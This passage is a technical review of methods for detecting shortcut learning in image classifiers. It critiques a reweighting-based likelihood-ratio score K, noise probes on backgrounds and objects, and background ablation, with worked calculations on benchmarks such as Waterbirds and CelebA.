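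where σ²_core is the variance of the noise on the class numbers and σ²_spu the variance of the noise on the attribute numbers. A high r means that the attribute is easier to read than the class. Making the model larger increased its error on the worst group only when both r and the majority share were high enough. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches a similar result by mathematical analysis: the paper links the spurious correlation that a model learns to the strength of the correlation in the data and to the simplicity of the spurious feature.

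Mutual information depends only on how often class and attribute occur together. Bell and colleagues built two datasets, Citybirds and Animals vs. Plants, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds, so all three have the same mutual information in training. Citybirds shows the birds in front of either streets and city centres or farms and fields. Animals vs. Plants is the dataset in which a simple classifier could not tell Asia from Europe. K is 1.32 for both Waterbirds and Citybirds, but only 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants.

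### The formula and the group weights

K is the logarithm of a ratio of two likelihoods:

K = log [ P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_RW) / P(Y_wg | X_wg, M_ERM) ]

X_wg stands for the images in the worst test group and Y_wg for their correct labels. M_ERM is the ERM model. M_RW is the reweighted model, the same network trained with each image weighted inversely to the size of its group:

wᵢ = N / N(aᵢ, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of training images, and N(aᵢ, yᵢ) is the number that share the attribute value and class of image i. (A sentence in the appendix by Bell and colleagues calls the weight "proportional" to group size, but their formula and main text make it inverse.) For Waterbirds, the formula gives these weights:

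| Group | Training images | Weight per image | Share of the ERM loss | Share of the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.4 | 73% | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 26.1 | 4% | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 85.6 | 1% | 25% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 4.5 | 22% | 25% |

The shares assume the same average loss in every group. Under ERM, a rule that looks only at the background does well. Reweighting penalizes this shortcut because the images the rule gets right then carry only half the total weight, so it does no better than guessing.

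### Computing K step by step

1. Train the ERM model. For images, Bell and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 until the loss on the validation set stopped improving.
2. Count the images in each training group, calculate the weights, and train the same network again in the same way with the weighted loss.
3. Find the worst test group. For Waterbirds this is presumably the 642 waterbirds on land, where ERM models usually make the most errors.
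4. For every image in that group, record the probability that each model gives to the correct label.
5. Take logarithms, average them for each model, and subtract the ERM average from the reweighted average.

As an illustration, suppose the ERM model gives the correct labels a geometric mean probability of 0.20, and the reweighted model 0.75. Then

K = ln(0.75 / 0.20) = ln 3.75 ≈ 1.32

which is the value for Waterbirds. Many other pairs of probabilities would give the same K, as long as one is about 3.75 times the other.

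The published values of K are almost certainly averages per image, although the printed formula doesn't include the averaging in step 5. Under that formula, the likelihood of a group is the product of the probabilities for all its images, so the example, with 642 images, would give a K of about 850. A K of 1.32 calculated this way would mean that the reweighted model was better by only about 0.2% per image. That is hard to believe, since Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0% with the same kind of weighting.

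The average also makes K easier to interpret. Networks of this kind train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. K is therefore the ERM model's average loss on the worst group minus the reweighted model's. It measures how much of the harm reweighting can undo.

### Published values

The last column is e^K, the factor by which reweighting multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct label, assuming natural logarithms.

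| Dataset | Classes | Suspected shortcut | K | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or other hair | Gender | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| CheXpert | Finding or no finding | Race and gender | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land | 1.32 | 3.7 |
| Citybirds | Waterbird or landbird | Urban or rural | 1.32 | 3.7 |
| Coloured digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant | Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 1.2 |
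| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| NICO++ | Objects, plants and animals | Setting | −0.47 | 0.6 |

The order is mostly as one would hope. Citybirds and Waterbirds, which differ only in their backgrounds, get the same value, and Animals vs. Plants ranks near the bottom.

K is lower for the coloured digits than for Waterbirds, even though the ERM model relies heavily on colour. The deliberately wrong labels are probably a reason. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a model that reads the shapes perfectly does best by assigning a probability of 0.75 to the label it expects. Its geometric mean probability for the recorded labels is then 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25 ≈ 0.57. The best method Bell and colleagues tried reached 71.09% accuracy on the worst group, which is consistent with a ceiling of 75%. The numerator of K also has a ceiling, so noisy class labels can make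 heavy reliance on a shortcut look moderate.

On NICO++, the reweighted model did worse than the ERM model on the worst group. Bell and colleagues conclude that spurious correlation is not a main source of difficulty in that dataset. A negative K may also mean that the weighting itself hurt the model, for example by making it fit a few images in very small groups. We can't tell from K alone which explanation is right.

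### Checks with correct annotations

If K works, it should rise as the spurious correlation gets stronger. Bell and colleagues generated versions of Waterbirds with different shares of birds on the matching background. For CelebA, they left out images to weaken the link between hair colour and gender, keeping the total number constant. K rose with the strength of the correlation in both datasets. The Waterbirds result is especially useful because the researchers planted the correlation themselves and the birds stayed the same. (They also added pixel noise and flipped attribute labels, and both changed K.)

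The reweighted model is one possible reference, so Bell and colleagues repeated the calculation with GroupDRO as the reference instead. Across all the benchmarks and modified datasets, the two versions of K had a correlation of 0.97. They also recalculated K with other learning rates and batch sizes, and every new set of values had a correlation above 0.9 with the original. They left NICO++ and Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from around the world, out of the batch-size check because training became unstable.

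These correlations show that the datasets keep roughly the same order, which is enough for comparing benchmarks. They are weaker evidence that individual values stay the same. If another learning rate doubled every K, or added 0.5 to each, the correlation would still be perfect. Even without such a shift, a correlation of 0.9 leaves a typical scatter of about 0.4 around the fitted line, given the standard deviation of about 0.9 among the eight values in the table. That scatter is larger than the K of Animals vs. Plants. A correlation of 0.97 still leaves a scatter of about 0.2.

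The checks also covered a limited set of training settings. Bell and colleagues always gave both models the same learning rate and batch size, but an auditor who receives a finished classifier may not know its settings and would then have to choose those of the reweighted model separately. The checks did not vary the penalty on large weights or the length of training. Both strongly affected the ERM model's worst-group accuracy in the Waterbirds experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, and the denominator of K would have changed with that accuracy.

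### What sort of ratio K is

K is not a Bayes factor in the usual statistical sense. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data after averaging over all the parameter values that each hypothesis allows:

P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ

D is the data, θ the parameters, and p(θ | M) the prior probability density of the parameters under model M. K does not average over this prior, because each likelihood comes from a single trained network with fixed parameters. The two networks also have the same architecture and differ only in their training objective, so they could in principle represent the same functions. "Held-out log-likelihood ratio of two fitted models" would be a more accurate name for K.

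The name "Bayes factor" can mislead, because statisticians read Bayes factors as strength of evidence and K is an effect size. If the worst group of Animals vs. Plants has 642 test images, as in Waterbirds, a K of 0.22 per image adds up to a log ratio of about 141 for the group. That would be overwhelming evidence that one network predicts these labels better than the other, but it would not be evidence of a shortcut, and Bell and colleagues rightly treat 0.22 as low.

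K has no threshold for what counts as low, but Bell and colleagues don't need one because they use K to choose a method for a new dataset. They recommend calculating the dataset's K, finding the benchmark with the closest K, and choosing the method that works best on that benchmark. In their trial, this approach achieved or tied for the best worst-group accuracy on five of eight datasets, mostly by small margins.

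A shortcut test needs a cut-off and an estimate of how often it gives the wrong answer. Animals vs. Plants is a single control, so it can't show how much K varies among models without a shortcut. MetaShift has an even lower K, but we don't know whether its ERM model ignored the indoor and outdoor scenes. To estimate error rates, researchers would have to calculate K for many models and establish in some other way whether each one uses a shortcut.

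The published values also come without error bars. *Measured or Real?* (2026) points out that numbers computed from trained models change when researchers retrain with a new random seed. In one of its examples, difficulty scores for individual images were averaged over two training runs, and some of their estimated reliabilities were still near or below zero. K should be steadier than those scores because it averages over a group of images, but it still depends on two training runs. Repeating both runs several times would show how much of a difference such as 1.35 versus 1.32 is noise.

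*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes an audit that also needs a reference model with reduced bias. The researchers retrained the auxiliary models and repeated the analysis, a kind of check that K lacks, and the audit still found groups of images with many errors.

### Confidence and class balance

K can change even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose an ERM model classifies 60% of the worst group correctly, giving the correct label a probability of 0.98 on those images and 0.02 on the rest. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.21. A more confident model that makes the same mistakes might give 0.999 and 0.001, and its geometric mean would be only 0.06. Compared with a reweighted model whose geometric mean is 0.75, K would be 1.29 for the first model and 2.48 for the second. This difference in K is larger than the one between Waterbirds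 and CelebA, so it is worth reporting the worst-group accuracies of the two models being compared next to K.

As a side effect, the group weights also balance the classes. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one as 3.31 to 1 in Waterbirds and 5.71 to 1 in CelebA. The smallest group in each dataset, waterbirds on land and blond men respectively, belongs to the smaller class. A model trained on balanced classes tends to give that class a higher probability whether or not there is a shortcut.

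By a rough calculation, balancing the Waterbirds classes multiplies a perfectly calibrated model's odds of "waterbird" by 3.31. This raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.89, which adds 0.23 to K. K is about that large for Animals vs. Plants, so class balance could explain all of it if the worst group there is also in the smaller class. A probability of 0.20 rises to 0.45, which adds 0.82 to K, well over half of the 1.32 in the worked example.

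Real networks are not perfectly calibrated, so these figures only indicate the possible size of the effect. Class balance can't explain why K rises with the planted correlation in Waterbirds, because the number of birds in each class stays the same. But class imbalance makes the absolute value of K hard to interpret, because an imbalanced dataset could get a sizeable K without any shortcut. A fairer denominator would be an ERM model trained with class weights, so that the two models differ only in how they treat the attribute.

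### When the reweighted model keeps the shortcut

The most serious objection to K is that it can produce false negatives. K compares a model that may use the shortcut with one that is supposed not to. If both use it, they give the correct labels similar probabilities on the worst group, and K is close to zero. In the worked example, the ERM model gave the correct labels a probability of 0.20. If the reweighted model had reached only 0.25, K would have been 0.22, the same as for Animals vs. Plants, even though both models relied on the background.

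This can easily happen with large networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that loss weights affect a network early in training, but that their effect fades if the network can separate the training classes. The weights multiply the loss, which is close to zero once the network fits an image almost perfectly, so even a weight of 85.6 then makes little difference. A large network can satisfy the weighted objective on the Waterbirds training set without learning much about the birds, by using the background for 4,555 images and memorising the other 240.

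Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues measured the effect on new images by training ResNet-10 networks of different widths on CelebA, all with group weights. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. Wider networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst test group wrong. For Waterbirds they used simpler classifiers on features from a fixed network. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, while the models large enough to fit every training image had errors of at least 42.4%.

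Longer training can have a similar effect. LaBonte and colleagues weighted the classes in CelebA rather than the groups, and trained for about three times as many steps as usual. Worst-group accuracy improved and then collapsed, probably because the network overfitted the few blond men. The group weights in K are more extreme than these class weights. Each of the 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images gets a weight of about 117.

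The 0.97 correlation with GroupDRO is less reassuring than it seems, because GroupDRO can fail for the same reason. With ordinary regularisation, the CelebA networks of Sagawa and colleagues fitted almost every training image, and worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% for both GroupDRO and ERM. A K based on those two models might well have been close to zero, even though gender was a shortcut. A much larger penalty on the weights largely removed this shortcut, raising GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%.

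The published K of 2.39 shows that Bell and colleagues did not run into this problem on CelebA. Stopping training when the validation loss levelled off probably helped. A large positive K requires a reference model that does much better on the worst group, so the objection applies only to low values, which an auditor would take as a clean result.

MultiNLI, a text dataset, may be an example. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the suspected shortcut is negation words. Bell and colleagues report a K of −0.15, calculated with BERT, a language network. But when Sagawa and colleagues compared tuned models on this dataset, worst-group accuracy was 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for group weighting and 77.7% for GroupDRO. GroupDRO's higher accuracy shows that some of the ERM model's errors on the worst group were avoidable, even though weighting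 did not reduce them. A K based on weighting would not reflect this.

An auditor can guard against the problem by checking the reweighted model before calculating K. If that model is still much more accurate on waterbirds over water than on waterbirds over land, it has probably kept the shortcut, and a low K means little. The auditor could then try stronger regularisation or stop training earlier. That requires validation images from the rare groups, which are often scarce outside artificial datasets.

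A reference model can have good worst-group accuracy and still encode the attribute in its features. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a GroupDRO model on CelebA that reached 86.3% accuracy on the worst group, yet a probe still predicted gender from its features with 92.5% accuracy. When they kept the features and trained a new last layer on the biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they got with features from an ERM model. They caution that neither result proves that the original GroupDRO model used gender. Only the model's output matters for K, so such a model could still be a good reference. But its K would not apply to a new classifier built on the same features.

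## Noise added to the background or the object

Gaussian noise changes every pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero. Its standard deviation, σ, sets the strength. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.25 typically shifts a pixel by about 64 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. A mask m restricts the noise to one part of the image x:

x_noisy = clip(x + σ · z ⊙ m)

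Here z holds one random draw per pixel and colour channel, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and "clip" limits values to the range from 0 to 1. Pixels where m is 1 get noise, and those where m is 0 stay unchanged. In a Waterbirds image, noise on the background makes the shortcut harder to read and leaves the bird intact, while noise on the bird does the reverse.

Noise that makes an image unrecognisable to a person may still leave information that a network can use. The noise in each pixel is independent, so it mostly averages out over a large area. Apart from a bias that clipping adds in very dark or very bright areas, noise with a σ of 0.25 shifts the average colour of 10,000 background pixels by only about 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level. A network could therefore still tell blue water from green forest after the noise has hidden the waves and the leaves.

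### The effect on K

Bell and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise on either the background or the bird, and calculated K for each version. They plot the results as curves without a table of values, so only the directions are certain. K fell as the background got noisier. It did not fall when they did the same to a version of the dataset in which bird and background were uncorrelated. Noise on the bird made K rise. The trends were the same when GroupDRO replaced the reweighted model as the reference. (For the rise, the main text points to the wrong panel of the figure, one that shows flipped attribute labels. The caption has it right.)

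A simplified calculation shows why K should behave this way. It assumes that, in an image of a waterbird on land, the bird's own pixels favour "waterbird" by odds of 20 to 1, and that both models combine the evidence perfectly. In the training set, landbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on land by 3,498 to 56, or about 62 to 1. When the land is visible, the ERM model's odds for "waterbird" are therefore 20 to 62, a probability of 0.24. The reweighted model counts all four groups equally, so the land favours neither class and the probability is 20/21, or 0.95. K is then ln(0.95 / 0.24) ≈ 1.37, close to the published 1.32.

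If noise hides the background completely, the ERM model has only the bird and the overall class sizes to go on. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, so the probability of the correct label rises to 0.86 and K drops to 0.10. The same calculation for other odds gives these values:

| Odds for "waterbird" from the bird's pixels | K, background readable | K, background hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
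| 20 to 1 | 1.37 | 0.10 |
| 5 to 1 | 2.42 | 0.33 |
| 1 to 1 | 3.46 | 0.77 |

Background noise moves a dataset from the middle column towards the right-hand one, because the ERM model loses the cue that misled it. Noise on the bird moves it down the table, because the model has less evidence to counter the background. In the uncorrelated version, even a readable background contains no information about class, so K has the right-hand column's value with or without background noise and doesn't fall when noise is added. This also suggests that K should level off somewhat above zero under heavy background noise, since the group weights still correct for the shortage of waterbirds.

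A K that rises with noise on the bird does not mean that reweighting has produced a usable classifier. In the bottom row, where the bird is completely unreadable, the reweighted model can only guess. K is 3.46 there because the ERM model does far worse than guessing, giving the correct label a probability of 0.016. The bird's outline stays visible under the noise that Bell and colleagues used, so their curve need not come near 3.46.

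Mutual information stays at 0.54 bits throughout because pixel noise doesn't change the annotations. Bell and colleagues say that in the extreme case where the background is pure noise, the correlation would have no practical importance, however high the mutual information.

### Noise in training and noise at test time

The lower K under background noise is probably not a false negative in these experiments. Bell and colleagues worry that networks could memorise the noise, which suggests that they added it to the training images as well as the test images. If so, the networks had less chance to learn the shortcut, and the lower K is correct. The evidence would be stronger with an independent check, such as swapping the backgrounds on clean images and counting how many predictions change.

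The same low K can be a false negative when applied to a different classifier. Suppose an auditor has only noisy, compressed copies of a developer's training images. The auditor trains an ERM model and a reweighted model on the copies and gets a low K, which is right for those two models. But the developer's classifier learned from the clean images and may use the background heavily.

Noise that appears only at test time cannot change the classifier. On a waterbird photographed on land, the noise hides the misleading scenery, so the classifier may do better than on the clean image. In the simplified calculation, K again falls from 1.37 to 0.10 if the classifier treats the hidden background as missing evidence. Here the low K is a false negative, because the classifier still uses the background whenever it is visible. The value of K does not distinguish this case from the previous one, so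 anyone who reports K for noisy images needs to say which images had the noise.

Noise over the whole image can also affect shortcut bias. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, studied the coloured digits, where a network learns colour almost immediately and shape only later. They measured shortcut bias from 0 to 1 by comparing pairs of images that agree in one feature and differ in the other. A network that relies only on colour scores 1, because it separates digits of the same class that differ in colour and groups digits of different classes that share a colour. When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a σ of 0.5 to the inputs, the bias increased, although the noise contained no information about class.

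They explain this with a result from random matrix theory. Consider the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, and suppose that a feature contributes a pattern of strength β to it. If random noise of strength σ enters the table and β is no larger than σ, the pattern is lost in a large dataset. If β is larger, the squared alignment between the pattern that can be recovered and the true one approaches

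1 − σ² / β²

A feature twice as strong as the noise keeps an alignment of 0.75, while one 1.2 times as strong keeps about 0.31. Noise therefore obscures weaker features first, and in the coloured digits the weaker feature is shape. The theorem models noise in the similarity table rather than in the pixels, so it illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict how much noise a given network can tolerate. Still, it implies that a grainy camera could make a classifier more dependent on an obvious background. A higher reading from a shortcut test would then reflect a real increase in dependence.

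### Noise as a probe

Some researchers deliberately add noise to one region of each test image and measure how much accuracy a trained model loses. Singla and Feizi (2021) did this with networks trained on ImageNet in *Salient ImageNet*. To choose the regions, they first picked, for each of 232 classes, the five neurons near the output of a ResNet-50 that contributed most to the class's score. They used a network trained to resist small input changes designed to fool it, because its neurons are easier to interpret. Paid online workers looked at the images that activated each neuron most strongly and judged whether the neuron responded to the object or to something else. The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 neurons as spurious, in 93 classes.

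For each neuron, Singla and Feizi then took the class's 65 most strongly activating images, used the neuron's activation map on each image as a mask, and added noise with a σ of 0.25 inside it. Black patches would have been simpler, but the networks had never seen them in training, so their unfamiliarity alone might have lowered accuracy.

The clearest case is the drake, where a standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the clean images. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core region. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because with five regions per class the comparison can pick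 the most sensitive spurious region and the least sensitive core one. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used hand-drawn masks of whole objects. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as ship, bird and truck. They fitted a new last layer to each pretrained network, which brought them all above 90% accuracy. Then they added noise to either the object or the background of the roughly 5,000 test images, at seven strengths from 30/255 to 210/255, with ten random draws each.

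Comparing the two losses directly would be unfair to networks that tolerate noise well, because they lose little accuracy in either case. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide the gap by the largest gap possible. If a_bg and a_fg are the accuracies under background and foreground noise, and ā is their average, the relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā))

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is a network's accuracy with noise on the background minus its accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible given the average of the two. A network with accuracies of 95% and 85% has an RFS of 0.5, because accuracies that average 90% can differ by at most 20 points. A network with accuracies of 55% and 45% has the same ten-point gap but an RFS of 0.1, because accuracies that average 50% can differ by up to 100 points. A negative RFS means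 that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background on average. ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes had the lowest RFS, which surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to weakness against such changes. Sensitivity also depended heavily on the class. Several networks were often more sensitive to the background when the object was a ship, and attribution maps highlighted water and coasts. The paper mentions a second such class, but names it as birds in one place and cats in another. The maps overlapped with the object by about the same amount for networks with very different RFS, so the maps alone would not have revealed the differences between networks.

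*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) repeated the earlier ImageNet test on 42 networks and corrected several faults in it. The original test had used different sets of images to measure the effect of noise on core and spurious regions, and the two kinds of mask could overlap. The spurious masks were also less dependable. In a larger set of annotations, workers confirmed that 86.8% of the spurious masks highlighted the same thing from image to image, compared with 96.5% of the core masks. The new test used only images with a core mask, enlarged the mask to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious.

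Singla and colleagues found that convolutional networks such as ResNets averaged 0.41 on a score defined like RFS, while transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, averaged 0.23. They conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features. In RIVAL10, however, the RFS of transformers rose with the noise level while that of ResNets barely changed. Transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets, but only at low noise levels. Singla and colleagues used a single σ of 0.25, which is about 64/255 and near the bottom of the RIVAL10 range. Stronger noise might have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

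All these studies assume, as Singla and colleagues put it, that noise in a region has no effect on a model that doesn't use the region's content. This assumption seems too strong. Noise adds its own edges and textures, so a network that ignores water may still react to random specks where the water was. The test can therefore give a false positive, because accuracy can fall a lot even if the network doesn't rely on the background. It can also give a false negative, because a network that uses only the background's average colour might lose almost no accuracy under moderate noise.

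The probe becomes even harder to interpret if the network has trained on noise. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with noise outside the core regions, hoping to make them rely less on the background. The networks fitted the noise and did worse on clean images, so the researchers left the noise out of randomly chosen batches. Accuracy with noise outside the core regions then rose from 52.0% to 59.2%, but the standard deviation over four runs was 6.4 points. The networks may have used the background less, or they may only have got used to this kind of noise. Accuracy with noise *on* the core regions stayed near 12%, so they had at least not become tolerant of noise everywhere.

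The rankings of architectures date from 2022 and may not hold for newer networks. The class effect has some later support from *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested several versions of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, on 33,000 pictures with varied backgrounds instead of added noise. Classes that depended strongly on the background in one version mostly did so in the others, although one class lost 20% of its accuracy in one version and 80% in another.

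### Noise that becomes a shortcut

If noise varies with the class, unlike the noise discussed so far, a network can learn to recognise the noise. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, created such a shortcut in chest X-rays from CheXpert and photographs of skin lesions from ISIC. They added faint random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.15 for each pixel, and varied how closely it followed the class in training, up to a perfect match. In the test images, the noise was equally common in both classes.

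The study compared the share of diseased cases that a ResNet-18 detected in images that fitted the training pattern with the share it detected in images that broke that pattern. A gap of 1 between these shares means that the network detected every diseased case in the first set and none in the second.

| Training data | Gap, chest X-rays | Gap, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No planted noise | 0.131 | 0.409 |
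| Noise follows class, 75% | 0.445 | 0.253 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.274 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the noise matched the disease label perfectly, the networks learned to detect noise and nothing useful about disease. They may not have needed the noise's texture to detect it, because brightness could also have given it away. Noise between 0 and 0.15 has a mean of 0.075, so if Boland and colleagues simply added it to the image, it made the whole picture slightly brighter.

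The network in the top row had never seen the planted noise, yet its accuracy gap on skin lesions was 0.409, larger than the gaps of the networks trained with the noise at 75% and 85%. Boland and colleagues suspect that the noise destroys fine texture that the network needs. An auditor who saw only the gap would wrongly suspect this network of having learned the shortcut.

Noise spread over the whole image is also hard to remove as a shortcut by changing the training images. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, reduced the gap on chest X-rays from 0.991 to 0.126 when the planted shortcut was a small square in a random place. When the shortcut was noise, the gap with CutMix was 0.993, probably because every patch contains the noise.

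K would not detect a shortcut based on noise unless someone had annotated the noise. If the photographs of waterbirds came from a grainier camera, weighting the groups by land and water would leave the link between grain and class in place. Both models could use the grain, and K would stay low. An experimenter can also create the problem by accident, for example by adding noise only to the water scenes, so that the noise predicts water.

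Scanners could produce the same effect in hospitals. Pedersen and colleagues break down the training images for collapsed lung in PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, by the maker of the X-ray machine. One maker's 34,683 images include 29 cases, and the other's 34,439 include 219, so the disease is more than seven times as common in the second set. A noise pattern that identified the machine would therefore help a network predict the disease, as would the "R" in the corner of the first maker's images.

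## Backgrounds that are only partly removed

Background ablation means replacing or hiding the background of an image to see what a classifier does without it. For example, a tester who suspects that a classifier relies on the sea to recognise gulls can remove the sea from the images.

An ideal ablation would remove all information about the attribute, so nobody could tell from the edited picture whether the gull had been over water or land. It would also leave the gull intact and add no new cue, so a model that ignored backgrounds would give the same answer before and after. Any change in the predictions could then come only from the missing background.

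Real ablations remove the background only partly because every pixel needs a value, so the tester has to fill the background with something else. The tester also needs a mask that marks where the bird ends, and masks are rarely exact.

### What noise and other alterations leave behind

Bell and colleagues added noise to the birds in Waterbirds. The noise hid the plumage and bill colour, but each bird's outline, size and position stayed visible even at high noise levels. A pelican and a warbler have very different outlines, so a network could probably still classify many of the birds.

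K rises with noise on the bird, but the bird's silhouette remains even at the highest noise level. The direction of the change is still reliable, because losing the plumage makes the class harder to recognise. The size of the rise probably understates the effect of removing the bird completely.

The outline also makes it unfair to compare the curve for noisy birds with the curve for noisy backgrounds. A forest is mostly colour and texture, and heavy noise destroys most of both. But noise confined to a bird may even make its edge clearer, because coloured specks stand out against leaves better than brown feathers do.

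Incomplete removal causes different errors depending on what the tester meant to remove. If traces of the background remain, a model that relies on the background can keep using them, so its predictions barely change and the test gives a false negative. If the tester removes the object to see what the model can do with the background alone, traces of the object can lead to a false positive, because the model may use them to answer correctly and the tester wrongly credits the background.

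Some alterations are meant to remove only one kind of information. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) altered regions of ImageNet photographs in three ways.

| Alteration | Mainly removes | Mainly leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Greying | Colour | Shape and texture |
| Blurring | Fine texture | Colour and overall shape |
| Cutting the region into patches and randomly rotating each by a multiple of 90° | Long edges, and so shape | Colour and fine texture |

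Greying a region here means turning it black and white, not painting it solid grey. The researchers studied 5,000 pairs, each consisting of an ImageNet class and a neuron that contributed strongly to it. For each pair, they took the 65 images where the neuron's activation was strongest, altered the region that activated it, and measured the change in accuracy of a ResNet-50 and a small transformer.

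The effect of an alteration depended on the region. Colour mattered most for the body of the European green lizard. Shape mattered for the books in a picture of a bookcase, where rotating the patches changed the prediction to "tobacco shop". In one picture of a computer, blurring the keyboard and desk corrected a wrong prediction. A test that measures only falls in accuracy would not detect regions that harm the prediction in this way.

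Rotating patches often reduced the transformer's accuracy by almost nothing in cases where the ResNet lost more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to transformers' unusual tolerance of rotated or missing patches. Testing with rotation alone could therefore give a false negative for a transformer that relied on a region's colour or texture.

### Fillers that a network can memorise

If random noise stays fixed to each training image, a network can use it to identify the image. It could recognise the specks on each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and get the labels right without learning anything about birds. The reweighted model would benefit most from this, because those images carry the largest weights. It would then do badly on new waterbirds on land, and K would fall for a reason unrelated to the background. At moderate noise levels, where the background is still recognisable,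 that would be a false negative.

Because networks can memorise noise, Bell and colleagues also made a version of Waterbirds with a solid grey background. The result was equivalent to using 100% background noise. The grey background also lowered K when GroupDRO replaced the reweighted model.

This control makes memorised noise an unlikely explanation for the low K at the end of the background curve, because uniform grey contains nothing to memorise. It also reduces the concern that a network could detect a scene's average colour through the noise, because solid grey contains no trace of that colour. If the leftover colour had mattered much, the two values of K should have differed, unless another effect cancelled the difference.

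The control is a single point at the far end of the curve, so it can't rule out memorisation at intermediate noise levels. It also can't stop a network from memorising the birds. It doesn't help with the curve for noisy birds, since a solid grey bird would have the same outline as a noisy one.

Inexact masks could also leave some of the original background in the picture. Bell and colleagues applied the noise to the background pictures and the bird pictures separately. If a bird's mask included a sliver of water from the original photograph, that sliver would count as part of the bird and remain after any change to the background. Photographers usually find waterbirds near water, so such slivers could reveal the class, and the land and water labels would not record them.

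The networks in the grey control also seem to have been both trained and tested on grey backgrounds. A tester who pastes grey behind the birds and shows them to a network trained on ordinary photographs has a different problem, because that network was not trained on such backgrounds.

### Fillers that a network has never seen

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how a network responds to a filler that is new to it. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out increasing numbers of squares. With half the image blacked out, a ResNet-50 no longer spread its answers evenly over the 1,000 classes and instead favoured a few unrelated ones, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which somewhat resemble a photograph with black squares on it.

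Jain and colleagues call this effect of the filler on the predictions missingness bias. It appeared even when they removed the least important squares first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the network's new predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. They report similar conclusions for other fillers, networks and square sizes.

In a background ablation, missingness bias tends to produce a false positive. Accuracy falls after the edit, and the tester concludes that the model relied on the background, although it may only have reacted to the filler. Such a reaction probably explains at least part of the ERM model's worse-than-chance accuracy without backgrounds in the *ExMap* experiment. The bias can also produce a false negative. If a model responds to plain grey as it would to a calm lake, it will still classify waterbirds on grey as waterbirds, and the tester will miss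 its reliance on water.

The bias also undermines methods that rank image regions by importance. One popular method, LIME, hides different combinations of regions and records how the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours and found that explanations from different colours agreed little better than random ones. Hiding the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's predictions about as quickly as hiding regions chosen at random.

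Retraining the ResNet with half of the squares blacked out at random largely solved the problem. But retraining produces a new network, and test results for that network may not apply to the original.

A simpler precaution is to use several fillers. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes object cut-outs on black, on white and on 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, as in natural photographs. If a model gives the same answers on all three, a quirk of one filler is unlikely to explain them, but the hard edge of the cut-out, which all three share, still could. The noise pattern depends on the image's file name, which makes the pictures reproducible. This is harmless in testing, but a network could memorise the fixed noise if it were trained on these pictures.

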